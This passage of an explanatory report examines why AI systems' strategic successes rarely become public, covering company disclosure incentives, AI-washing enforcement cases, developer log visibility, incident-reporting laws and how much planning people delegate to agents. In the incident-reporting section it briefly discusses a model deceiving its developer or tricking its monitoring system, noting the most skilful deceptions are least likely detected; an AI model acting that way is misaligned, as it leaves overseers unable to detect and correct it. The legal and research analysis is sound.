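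The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate, so it was not false, but it omitted how close the estimate was to two and how unsure the company was about whether the true figure was above or below two. Proprietary cost explains this omission less well than it explains the November redactions, since a rival could hardly use the number 1.97 to build a better model. Anthropic may have wanted a simpler sentence or to avoid the attention that a figure of two would bring, but the two texts alone do not show which.

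In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the August report revealed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that Anthropic did not have to disclose. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the report disclosed an internal model that the company had no plans to release. Customers could not have learned of this model by using Anthropic's products.

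In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that Anthropic had already reported the acceleration about six weeks before METR did. It estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document that describes the new model's abilities and risks. Mowshowitz observes that many people, including people at METR, were still surprised by METR's figure. Publishing a number in a long technical document does not guarantee that anyone will take it in.

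### Reasons to advertise

A developer can also gain more from publicity than from secrecy, because impressive results may attract customers, investors and researchers. When METR published its assessment, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had just told investors in its filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. On 10 November it amended the filing to state that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A company that investors are about to value has a high w in the example, though the law also requires it to disclose some information to them.

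Suppose a developer reports that its research agents finish half the tasks its staff give them. That figure gives rivals little to copy, and it advertises the kind of agent the developer sells. Readers will find the figure easier to believe if the developer also admits which tasks its agents usually fail.

The developer that reported the success rate chose which tasks to count and what counted as finishing them. The rate also measures only whether an agent finished its assigned work, so an experiment can count as a success even if a better strategist would not have run it.

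Self-reported speed-ups are even easier to publish and harder to interpret. In one system card, heavy users of Anthropic's AI estimated their own speed-up at a median of 2 times and a mean of over 3. wunan, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, doubted these estimates, citing METR's earlier trial as evidence that people overestimate such gains. Brinsa reports that in informal polls this October, Anthropic's staff answered with emoji that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average.

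The factor of 12 and METR's factor of two measure different things. Speeding up researchers' labour doesn't speed up progress by the same amount, because research also needs computing power for experiments, and ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra estimates that, under some simple assumptions, AI might have to speed up researchers' labour about tenfold to double the pace of progress. The staff could therefore be roughly right, but a marketing department would still prefer to publish the larger figure.

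Companies that sell AI tools have a particular reason to publish their customers' successes. If the sauce company used a negotiating product, the vendor would gain from a case study about the jars, but the sauce company would be worse off if the glassworks read it. Customers can often refuse to take part, so the published case studies would come disproportionately from those with little to lose, such as a large retailer negotiating its smallest contracts.

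Some companies advertise AI successes they have not had, a practice known as AI washing. In March 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled charges against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over false or misleading statements about their use of AI. Delphia had told clients that it fed their data into AI that could predict which companies were about to succeed, but the SEC found that Delphia had no such capability. The firms paid a combined $400,000 without admitting or denying the findings.

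Other cases concerned whether AI or people did the work. In January 2025, the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors about a system for taking drive-through orders, most of which still needed human intervention. Three months later, US prosecutors charged the founder of the shopping app Nate with fraud. They alleged that he had raised more than $40 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when the automation rate was effectively zero and workers in the Philippines completed them by hand.

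The incentive in these cases is the opposite of the purchasing manager's. She lets her director believe that a person devised the AI's plan because her employer pays for her judgement. Nate's investors were paying for AI, so its founder allegedly passed off people's work as a machine's. What someone is selling therefore partly determines whether the public hears too much or too little from them about AI's contribution.

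Regulators can also prove some exaggerations more easily than others. They can establish that a product did not exist, or that workers in another country did the work credited to the AI. The US Federal Trade Commission acted against DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer", partly because the company had never tested whether its product performed as well as a human lawyer. Even an honest customer would need many comparable negotiations to check a vendor's claim that its AI negotiates 4% better than human buyers. False claims about strategy may therefore last longer than false claims about automation, and they make true claims about strategy less convincing.

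### Announcing the result and keeping the method

A company can sometimes benefit from publicity without revealing its method by publishing only what it achieved. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and confirmed that they do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. They did not disclose their methods, which algorithms were affected, or exactly when they made the discoveries.

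The companies had first told the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. Full publication would mainly endanger other people, because an attacker could use the method against systems that still rely on the weak mathematics. Fear of rivals may have played a part, but the companies did not give it as a reason. Anthropic had published papers on a different branch of cryptography days earlier, so it does not keep all its findings in this field secret.

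Outsiders have reasons to believe the announcement even without seeing the proof. Both companies brought forward the replacement of their own vulnerable systems by several years, to the first half of 2027, an expense they would have little reason to take on if the claim were false. The government had also referred to the discoveries in a warning on 2 December. A sauce company that announced a 4% saving without explaining it could offer no comparable evidence.

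Partial disclosure left questions open, and conflicting official statements added to the confusion. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that a National Security Agency notice on 2 December called the discoveries a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information. The same day, three federal bodies, including the agency itself, found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets.

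The announcement is least informative about what the AI itself did. The companies wrote that researchers found the weaknesses "while testing unreleased models", but The Rupture Brief's headline credits the models. A model might have chosen the mathematical problem, planned the approach and carried it out, or a researcher might have made those choices and used the model for the calculations. The model would have displayed good research planning only in the first case, and the public can't tell from the announcement how close the models came to that.

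Announcing a result can also reveal part of the method. Once people know that an attack exists, they know that searching for one is worthwhile, which may be why the companies did not name the algorithms. Similarly, if the sauce company announces that it now pays 4% less, the glassworks' other customers learn that the glassworks can be persuaded to lower its prices. They may ask for the same discount, and the sales manager may offer the sauce company less at the next renewal to discourage such requests.

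### Which successes reach the public

Scientific and mathematical results are the easiest successes to publish. A theorem remains true after everyone has read it, publishing a proof first secures the credit, and outsiders can check it. Firms can also fairly safely reveal savings in time and labour, and success rates that show how well a product works without showing how to build it. A firm that sells AI has good reason to announce such results, so the public probably hears about most of the impressive ones, along with some false claims.

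Firms are less likely to publish an AI's successes against an opponent. A trading method stops working once enough people use it, and a bargaining plan works less well on a supplier who has read it. The firms that benefit often buy AI rather than sell it, so they have less reason to advertise its abilities, and a private firm may have no investors to impress. The public is more likely to hear that an AI wrote a company's purchasing software than that it outmanoeuvred the company's suppliers, even if it did both equally well.

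Secrecy matters less as a strategy ages. After the sauce company has signed a ten-year contract or switched to plastic jars, it loses little by explaining how it once negotiated a lower price for glass. Former employees may also talk, and a vendor may describe an unnamed food manufacturer that saved 4%. But by then the model that made the plan may be several versions old and no longer in use, so readers may not learn what current systems can do.

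## Who can read the logs and what the law makes firms report

When the sauce company signs its new jar contract, at least four parties hold part of the record of how it got the price. Suppose the purchasing manager used a negotiating assistant that a software company built on a large developer's model. The assistant sends her questions to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another, and passes the answers back to her. Both the software company and the developer can keep logs, which are stored records of prompts, outputs and actions.

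| Party | What it can hold | What it usually cannot reconstruct |
|---|---|---|
| The purchasing manager | Her conversation with the assistant, and her memory of calls and meetings | The instructions the product added to her questions, and any steps it took out of her sight |
| Her employer | The contract, invoices, work email and, if it pays for the assistant, perhaps her conversations | Advice she got through a private account, and why she followed it |
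| The company that built the product | The whole run of requests and answers, the tools the assistant used and the version of the model | What she agreed by phone, and how well the contract worked out |
| The model developer | Each request and answer, for as long as it keeps them | Which requests belong together, what happened outside the software, and how the deal ended |

None of the four can tell whether 4% was most of the available saving, because only the glassworks' sales manager knows the lowest price she would have accepted.

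The company that built the product can see the AI's planning best, because it can follow a negotiation from the first question to the last email. If the manager had used the developer's own chatbot instead, the developer would be the one able to do this.

### What a developer can see

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) shows that how much a developer can see of an agent's work depends on who runs the product. The researchers could follow the work of Claude Code, the company's own coding agent, from start to finish. They also studied a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a program or sending a message) from customers who use the model through the API. They analysed each of these calls on its own because the company had no reliable way to join the customers' separate requests into sessions.

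A negotiating plan is hard to recognise from single calls, because each action is routine and the skill lies in the order and timing of the actions. For example, an assistant might look up a second glassworks in January, email it a request for samples in February, and draft an offer in March.

However, a single call can include some of that history. Anthropic had its model read each call with context such as the earlier conversation. The March call will contain the January plan if the assistant resends the whole negotiation with every request, but not if it sends only the latest email. How much the developer sees therefore depends partly on how another company designed its software. If that company uses one developer's model for planning and another's for writing emails, neither developer sees the whole negotiation.

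The developer also may not know whether an action had any effect. One group of calls in the sample came from agents trading cryptocurrency for profit, and Anthropic could not determine whether anyone executed the trades its model ordered. It also believes many apparent data thefts in the sample were tests. A developer that saw its model outmanoeuvre a glassworks would have the same difficulty telling whether the glassworks was a real supplier or part of a training exercise. Nor could it see whether a person reviewed the plan before anyone acted on it.

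Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the customers' data themselves, so Claude classified it, scoring each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. The cryptocurrency traders averaged 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk, but neither score measures whether they traded well. In manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it classified a call as having no person involved, but it sometimes detected a person where there was none. These errors could make an AI's independent work look like a human's.

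Even complete session logs don't show what happened after the session. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, June 2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions but did not track later outcomes, including whether anyone used the code. A model read each transcript and judged whether the user had achieved their aim. A stricter measure, "verified success", also required hard evidence, such as a passed test, saved changes to the code or the user's explicit confirmation.

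No test can show that a negotiation over jars succeeded, so the manager would have to come back and type that the glassworks had agreed. People in management occupations had the highest rate of verified success in coding sessions, and Anthropic suggests this may simply be because they are more likely to confirm that they got what they wanted.

The researchers could check some of the model's labels against automatic records. Those records showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions it labelled as creating or changing code, but they don't capture planning. Another classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and credited each one to the user or to Claude, separating planning decisions (what to do) from execution decisions (how to do it). This is close to a search for AI strategy, but the classifier didn't grade the decisions, so a brilliant plan counted the same as an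 obvious one. The study also left out sessions in which Claude Code ran without a user taking part. These make up a substantial share of its activity, and they are where an AI is most likely to plan alone.

### How a rare success disappears from the totals

Both studies rely on privacy-preserving aggregation, which lets a developer learn about usage without its staff reading conversations. In the February study, a model read and scored each sampled call. The researchers grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged the scores in each cluster. The system dropped any cluster with too few distinct calls or too few customers, and the staff worked with the remaining clusters.

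The minimums protect customers' privacy. A cluster described as "food manufacturer plays two glassworks against each other" might contain only one customer, and the glassworks would know which one. But the minimums also remove rare successes. Anthropic acknowledges that a task will not appear in its analysis if only a few customers use Claude for it.

Suppose, for example, that 100 companies each get a remarkable result from a negotiation that takes 30 tool calls. A study samples one call in every 1,000 and drops clusters with fewer than 20 sampled calls. The negotiations produce 3,000 calls, but only about three enter the sample, so the study drops the cluster. A single coding project with 3,000 small edits would add about as many calls to the sample as all 100 negotiations together.

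The remarkable cases might instead fall into a larger cluster, such as "negotiate with suppliers", whose average would hide them. If the model scored the quality of planning in 1,000 negotiations and gave 997 of them 5 out of 10 and the other three 10, the cluster's average would be 5.015.

A developer could avoid much of this loss by grouping conversations differently. The model could flag every conversation in which the AI proposed a plan the user had not considered and the user later reported a good result. The jar contract might then join an office lease and a freight deal in a cluster called "unexpected strategy that worked". If the cluster held enough customers, staff could count the cases and describe them without identifying anyone.

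Someone has to think to ask that question, but it doesn't have to be the developer. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let three outside research groups design their own studies of aggregate usage data. Researchers with that kind of access could look for strategic successes without reading the purchasing manager's conversation.

### Why businesses want their records deleted

Records can be aggregated only while they still exist. A business buying access to a model may want a contract that requires the developer to delete the business's prompts after a fixed period, or not to store them at all. It may also want to bar the developer's staff from reading them except for narrow purposes, such as investigating abuse.

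The jar negotiation shows why a customer might insist on such terms. If the glassworks uses the same developer's model, one company could hold both the highest price the buyer would pay and the lowest price the seller would accept, so each side has good reason to want nobody to read its prompts. A law firm advising on the contract owes its client confidentiality, and emails in the prompts may contain personal details of people who never agreed to share them. A thief could also steal stored prompts, and deleting them removes that risk.

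Deleting logs hides strategic ability more than skill at quick tasks, because strategy takes longer to show results. With a 30-day limit, the log of a plan the AI suggested in January would be gone before the company signed the deal in March. If the plan included a supply guarantee that helped the company in a shortage two years later, the developer would have no log to connect with that result.

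The EU's voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models recognises a similar problem with accidents. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the code that covers the most advanced models. Its introduction warns that information leading up to a serious incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a developer learns of the incident. Developers who sign the code therefore accept that they need to document relevant information in advance. The sauce company could do the same for its successes by saving the manager's conversations, but it also has the most to lose if the glassworks reads them.

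### What triggers a report

The law could fill some of these gaps by requiring companies to report what they find. The most developed American rules are in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. They cover "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's RAISE Act copies much of SB 53. Its definitions are in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, and its reporting duties, which start on 1 January 2027, are in the Senate's *Section 1422* (2026).

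The EU's AI Act sets separate reporting duties for systems and for models. The European Commission's *Article 73* applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. For the most advanced general-purpose models, the code of practice explains how a developer can meet its duty to report. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises the code's terms.

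| Rules | What triggers an incident report | Who receives it, and when | What others can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic harm; death or injury after theft of a model or loss of control over it; or a model's deception of its developer that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | The state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | Reports are exempt from public-records requests. An anonymised yearly summary goes to the legislature and governor from 2027 |
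| New York's RAISE Act | The same | An office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | The same exemption, with a yearly summary from 2028 |
| Article 73 of the EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | National market surveillance authorities, within 2 to 15 days | Authorities must tell the European Commission. The article requires no publication |
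| EU code of practice | A serious incident involving one of the most advanced general-purpose models | The Commission's AI Office and national authorities, within 2 to 15 days | The AI Office treats submissions as confidential under the Act |

Both states also require a developer to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

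Almost everything in the second column is a harm, so a plan that saves the sauce company 4% triggers none of these reports, and a much more impressive plan might not either. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

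Under that definition, an AI that cheated suppliers out of $2 billion with no meaningful human oversight could trigger a report, because the list includes theft by false pretences. An AI that saved its user $2 billion through hard but lawful bargaining would not trigger one. An AI whose clever trading reduced the value of a rival's shares by $2 billion would not either, because both states exclude losses in share value.

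Deception of the developer is the exception, because a report can be due before anyone is hurt. A model that tricked its developer's monitoring system would be displaying strategic ability against an opponent, and the law would treat that as an incident. But the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and it must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. An AI that bluffs a glassworks about a rival quotation would not qualify, because it has not deceived its developer. The developer must also detect the deception before it can report it, so the most skilful deceptions are the least likely to be reported.

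The European rules leave the jar contract out too. Software for buying jars is unlikely to count as high-risk, and the European Commission's *Article 3* defines a serious incident entirely by its harms and legal breaches. The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reporting as an early warning system, but one for alerting authorities to "potentially harmful patterns" and important risks. Even these warnings may be slow to arrive. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the EU has postponed most duties for stand-alone high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, though the postponement does not clearly cover Article 73, the incident-reporting rule, which sits in a different chapter of the Act from those duties.

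After an incident, the code requires the developer to report a timeline, the chain of events, the model's involvement and an analysis of the root cause, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary. Such a report would help outsiders judge an AI's strategy. The developer must also monitor news reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other companies a way to report problems. No rule requires a developer to do the same for an unusually good negotiation, though it would learn much that its logs don't record.

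### Duties that do not wait for harm

The same laws also require disclosure before anything goes wrong. When a frontier developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue releases a new frontier model in California, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. New York will require the same. The developer may redact trade secrets, as Anthropic did in METR's assessment. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

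The European code covers model capabilities in more depth. Signatories commit to a full risk assessment before release and lighter evaluations throughout a model's life. They also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. These commitments apply to models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act ties to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model's abilities can therefore create a duty to assess and report even if it has never harmed anyone.

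Incident reports depend on harm or danger, but the law also addresses ability through the assessments, which are limited to large-scale risks. A developer might test strategic planning because it could help a model escape control, and might mention the result in its published summary. But the developer has no duty to find out whether customers are winning negotiations with the model's help, and the evidence it summarises may come entirely from its own tests.

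SB 53 requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request. New York's law has an exemption meant to withhold such assessments too, but it cites section 1421, while the duty to send them is in section 1422, so lawyers may dispute whether it covers them. If a developer let its AI run procurement and move large sums of money, as in the case Cotra put to Narayanan, officials would read about it only if the developer's assessment treated it as a catastrophic risk.

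Employees could tell officials what a summary omits, but SB 53's new protections cover only those who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, they must reasonably believe that the developer has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger, and report this to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people within the company. These provisions would not protect an engineer who told a newspaper that an unreleased model was very good at negotiating.

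Officials also need time and expertise to use what they receive. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter warned in 2025 that the AI Office had few staff, who always faced urgent deadlines, so scanning the frontier of AI development was "nobody's job". They recommended a dedicated foresight unit. Without one, officials might not compare a developer's estimate of when its models would reach the next tier of risk with other companies' estimates.

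Congress could replace some of the state duties. Both states can let developers meet their incident-reporting duties by following a federal rule that is at least as strict, although New York would still require copies of the reports. SB 53 also does not apply where federal law preempts it. But a federal law with the same triggers would still leave strategic successes unreported. Reporting them would require a trigger based on performance, such as a deployed model doing far better against human opponents than its developer had predicted from tests. Developers could comply fairly easily for their own products, but for customers who use the API, they would first need a way to link the requests and learn how the negotiations ended.

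## How much planning people hand to AI and why they hold back

People can overlook an AI's plan, or not report it, only if the AI made one. In most recorded use, people make the important decisions themselves instead of asking the AI for a plan. They then give it the work that follows and check on it soon afterwards.

### How long people leave an agent alone

The most detailed records come from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. In its February 2026 study of agents, Anthropic timed each turn from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile (the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled and people returned from their holidays to more narrowly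 defined work.

By default, Claude Code asks permission for every action, but users can choose to approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% for people with 750. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble. The sauce company's purchasing manager might likewise let her assistant write to the second glassworks without asking her, and step in when it starts to name prices.

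A long turn may involve no planning, since an agent can spend 45 minutes working through a list of repairs that a person wrote. Anthropic's later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions counted decisions instead, and found that on average people made about 70% of the planning decisions and Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions. In sessions where Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions, it took about 16 actions per instruction, compared with about 10 overall.

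Claude therefore made roughly 30% of the planning decisions, so it is not rare for people to leave planning to AI. Most of these decisions were probably small. Deciding how to fix a faulty login page, for example, counts as planning, but nobody is working against the agent and the result is visible within minutes.

The count may also miss some of the AI's planning. In the February study, Claude's most common reason for stopping on its own (35% of such stops) was to offer the user a choice between approaches. If the purchasing manager picks "get a rival quotation" from the AI's list of three options, she makes the decision, but the AI came up with the idea. The count also excludes sessions that ran without a user.

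Outside coding tools, developers often take planning away from an agent before releasing it to customers. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed the builders of 86 systems in production or pilot use during 2025. In 68% of the systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the agent's work. The researchers also interviewed 20 teams and found that they had deliberately given up capability for control. Some ran old models alongside new ones because an upgrade could break a product tuned to the older model's behavior. Customers of such a product may never see how well a current model can plan.

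For *Agentic AI in Industry*, Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies and placed each company on a scale from 0 (employees using AI privately) to 5 (agents that monitor and repair software by themselves). Seven companies had reached Level 1, where the firm provides AI assistants. Four had reached Level 2, where an agent owns one bounded task such as reviewing code. One was at Level 3, where agents pass subtasks to each other under a person's direction. None reported production use at Level 4 or 5. The researchers recruited through professional networks that favoured people who already knew about AI, so other firms may well delegate less.

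### Autonomy that goes unused

Anthropic concludes from its February study that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. The evidence is suggestive. The longest turns grew smoothly, but if ability were the only limit, they should have jumped whenever a better model came out. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

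Anthropic also compared its longest turns, about 42 minutes at the 99.9th percentile, with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. It warned that the figures are not directly comparable, because METR's is in human working time. A model working seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes, and the apparent gap would disappear. The smooth growth is better evidence of an overhang, because it suggests people were still learning how much they could hand over to models they already had.

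People sometimes keep planning to themselves because the AI lacks information, rather than because they distrust it. A practitioner quoted in *Agentic AI in Industry* described "an unfair comparison between the developer and the agents", since the developer has facts that the agents lack. Company knowledge is scattered across departments and old documents, and confidentiality may prevent companies from sharing it with an outside model. For example, a purchasing manager might know that the owner of a glassworks that supplies her company is about to retire, and that its last price rise followed a quarrel over late payment. An AI that has only the contract and the invoices could be a better strategist than she is and still produce a worse plan. She would be right to do the planning herself, but nobody would find out how well the AI could have planned with her knowledge.

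### From half the time to nearly always

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the longest 50% time horizon for a public model at 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, meaning that the model succeeds at about half of tasks that long. Few managers would hand over a contract at those odds, so managers need to know how long a task can be before the AI's success rate falls below 90% or 99%.

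The philosopher Toby Ord offered a simple way to estimate this in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Suppose a task consists of many steps, any of which could end the attempt, and longer tasks have proportionally more of them. An agent would then run the same risk of failure in every minute of the task, with minutes counted in human working time. Its success rate would decay like a radioactive substance, halving with each additional stretch of length h, where h is the 50% horizon:

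S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

Setting the success rate S(t) equal to a required reliability p and solving for t gives the longest task the agent can complete that reliably:

t = h × ln(1/p) / ln 2.

For p = 0.8 the multiplier is 0.32, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. If h is 27 hours, the agent could do 8.7-hour tasks at 80% reliability, 4.1-hour tasks at 90%, and only 23-minute tasks at 99%.

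Ord no longer assumes a constant failure rate. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) quotes his newer conclusion that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". It also cites Hamilton (2026), who fitted a more flexible curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the time scale and κ sets whether the risk rises or falls. A κ of 1 gives Ord's constant rate, and a lower κ means the risk is highest early on. Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models. This curve raises the multiplier in the formula to the power 1/κ, which shortens the reliable horizons.

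| Required success rate | Constant failure rate (κ = 1) | κ = 0.9 | κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 7.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 3.3 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 15 minutes | 1.4 minutes |

A failure rate that falls over the course of a task makes matters worse because all four rows assume the same 50% horizon. If fewer failures come late in a task, more must come early, so even short tasks carry some risk.

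Two sets of published figures fit a falling failure rate better than a constant one. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, noted that METR estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5. A constant rate would have given an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, and the reported 25 minutes corresponds to a κ of about 0.67. However, METR reads both horizons off one fitted curve, so the 80% figure partly reflects the shape of curve it chose.

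The other figures come from real work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents at OpenAI completed without human intervention 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If the failure rate were constant throughout a task, doubling the task's length would square the success rate, so agents would have completed about 21% of the longer tasks, well below the reported 35%.

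Yet neither comparison proves that agents become safer as they work through a task. Suppose an AI never fails at sorting invoices and always fails at negotiation within an hour. Across a mixture of both tasks, its failure rate would drop to zero after the first hour, because only invoices would be left. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* shows that horizon curves cannot distinguish such a mixture from a real decline within each task, although running the same tasks repeatedly can. The purchasing manager can relax after the AI's first week if failure becomes less likely within each task, but if some tasks are just riskier than others, she needs to know which kind hers is.

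The newest figure, 27 hours, is also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that if the human completion times were systematically off by as much as they usually vary between people, METR's horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For the 27 hours, that means a range of about 12 to 62 hours. The rate at which horizons double was much more robust.

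The bottom row of the table has a further problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. A company that wanted 99% reliability might therefore gain very little by cutting a 20-minute task into 2-minute pieces.

Horizons in everyday work appear to be shorter still. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with an extrapolation from benchmark scores, which put the 80% horizon at 26.7 hours. That was 133 times his central estimate for work inside OpenAI and 177 times his estimate for Google, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. Such figures are very sensitive to impossible tasks, since no agent would reach 80% at any task length if one assigned task in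 five could not be completed. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also found a shortfall. She gave six models real tasks from her employer, the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

### Errors that nobody sees

An obvious failure does limited harm, because someone can redo the work. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tests for failures that are harder to notice. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has models edit real documents from 52 professional fields, such as accounting ledgers, recipes and sheet music.

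The researchers used edits that can be undone, so they didn't have to write a correct answer for every task. For example, they might ask a model to split a ledger into separate files by type of expense, then ask it in a fresh session to merge the files in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger. After ten such round trips, or 20 interactions, a program written for that field compared the result with the original document.

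Across 19 models, the documents lost half their content on average. With the three strongest models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, they lost about 25%. The researchers called a model ready for delegation in a field if it scored at least 98% after 20 interactions. Python programming was the only field where most models were ready, and Gemini, the best model, was ready in 11 of 52 fields. Giving four models tools for reading files and running code made them slightly worse, though the researchers did not use an optimised agent system.

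Newer models have since replaced all three, and the test is harsher than most office work, since few people have a document rearranged and restored ten times. The pattern of errors matters more than the exact score. The models mostly preserved a document but occasionally damaged it badly without warning. Results after a few interactions were also a poor guide to results after many. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% after two interactions, but GPT 5 ended at 48% and Kimi K2.5 at 64%.

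The sauce company might pass a table of volumes and price bands through an AI many times during a three-month negotiation. If the AI drops a zero from one band in February, it may reason well from the wrong number in March. The manager would then see a foolish offer and could easily conclude that the AI is a poor strategist, even though its mistake was in copying the table.

### What checking costs

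She could protect herself by checking everything. Suppose planning the negotiation takes her W hours, the AI's plan is good with probability p, and she needs c hours to judge it. If she finds it bad, she plans the negotiation herself. Delegating then takes her c + (1 − p)W hours on average, so it saves time only if c is less than pW.

Suppose W is 8 hours and p is 0.8. If she can judge the plan in one hour, delegating takes 2.6 hours on average. If judging it takes seven hours, because she has to study the glass market and consider how the sales manager will respond, delegating takes 8.6 hours on average, which is longer than doing the planning herself. Programmers are often closer to the first case, because they can do much of the checking with tests.

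Even code can be slow to check. Two practitioners in *Agentic AI in Industry* said that for complex or niche tasks, writing the code from scratch was faster than going through the AI's version line by line. Every company at Level 2 required a person to verify the agents' work, and one in a safety-regulated industry required two people for each code review. As agents produce more, this review becomes the bottleneck.

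The alternative is to delegate without checking. Suppose the manager's eight hours are worth $400, while a bad plan would cost the company $10,000. If she never made a bad plan, delegating would save money only if the AI failed less than 4% of the time. With a 27-hour horizon and a constant failure rate, that limits her to tasks of about 1.6 hours. If 10% of her own plans go wrong, delegating saves money as long as the AI fails less than 14% of the time, and the limit rises to about 5.9 hours. If slightly more than 15% of them go wrong, she should delegate the whole eight-hour job.

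The horizon comes from software tasks, so these numbers illustrate the trade-off but do not predict how well an AI would negotiate with a glassworks. They do show that how much she should delegate depends heavily on how often she fails, and she is unlikely to know that from the few negotiations she handles each year.

### Who answers for a bad plan

The company remains responsible for the outcome. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger because the chatbot on its website had given them wrong information about discounted fares for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In the United States, nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which lets software agents form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. An AI that agreed to buy ten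 million jars could therefore commit the sauce company to paying for them.

This gives companies a reason to let AI draft offers but not accept them. A spending limit or a rule that a person must sign would contain most of the danger without stopping the AI from planning. But a person who has to sign an offer will want to understand it, so she will still have to do the work of checking it.

The manager's personal risk depends more than the company's on whether she or the AI made the plan. A failed plan gives her a bad year either way, but if the plan was the AI's, she also has to explain why she trusted it. If her director reacts like the participants in Nyilasy and colleagues' lending experiments, he will blame her more because she worked with an AI, so she may keep doing the planning herself even when the AI would do it better on average.

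### Easy to check, first to go

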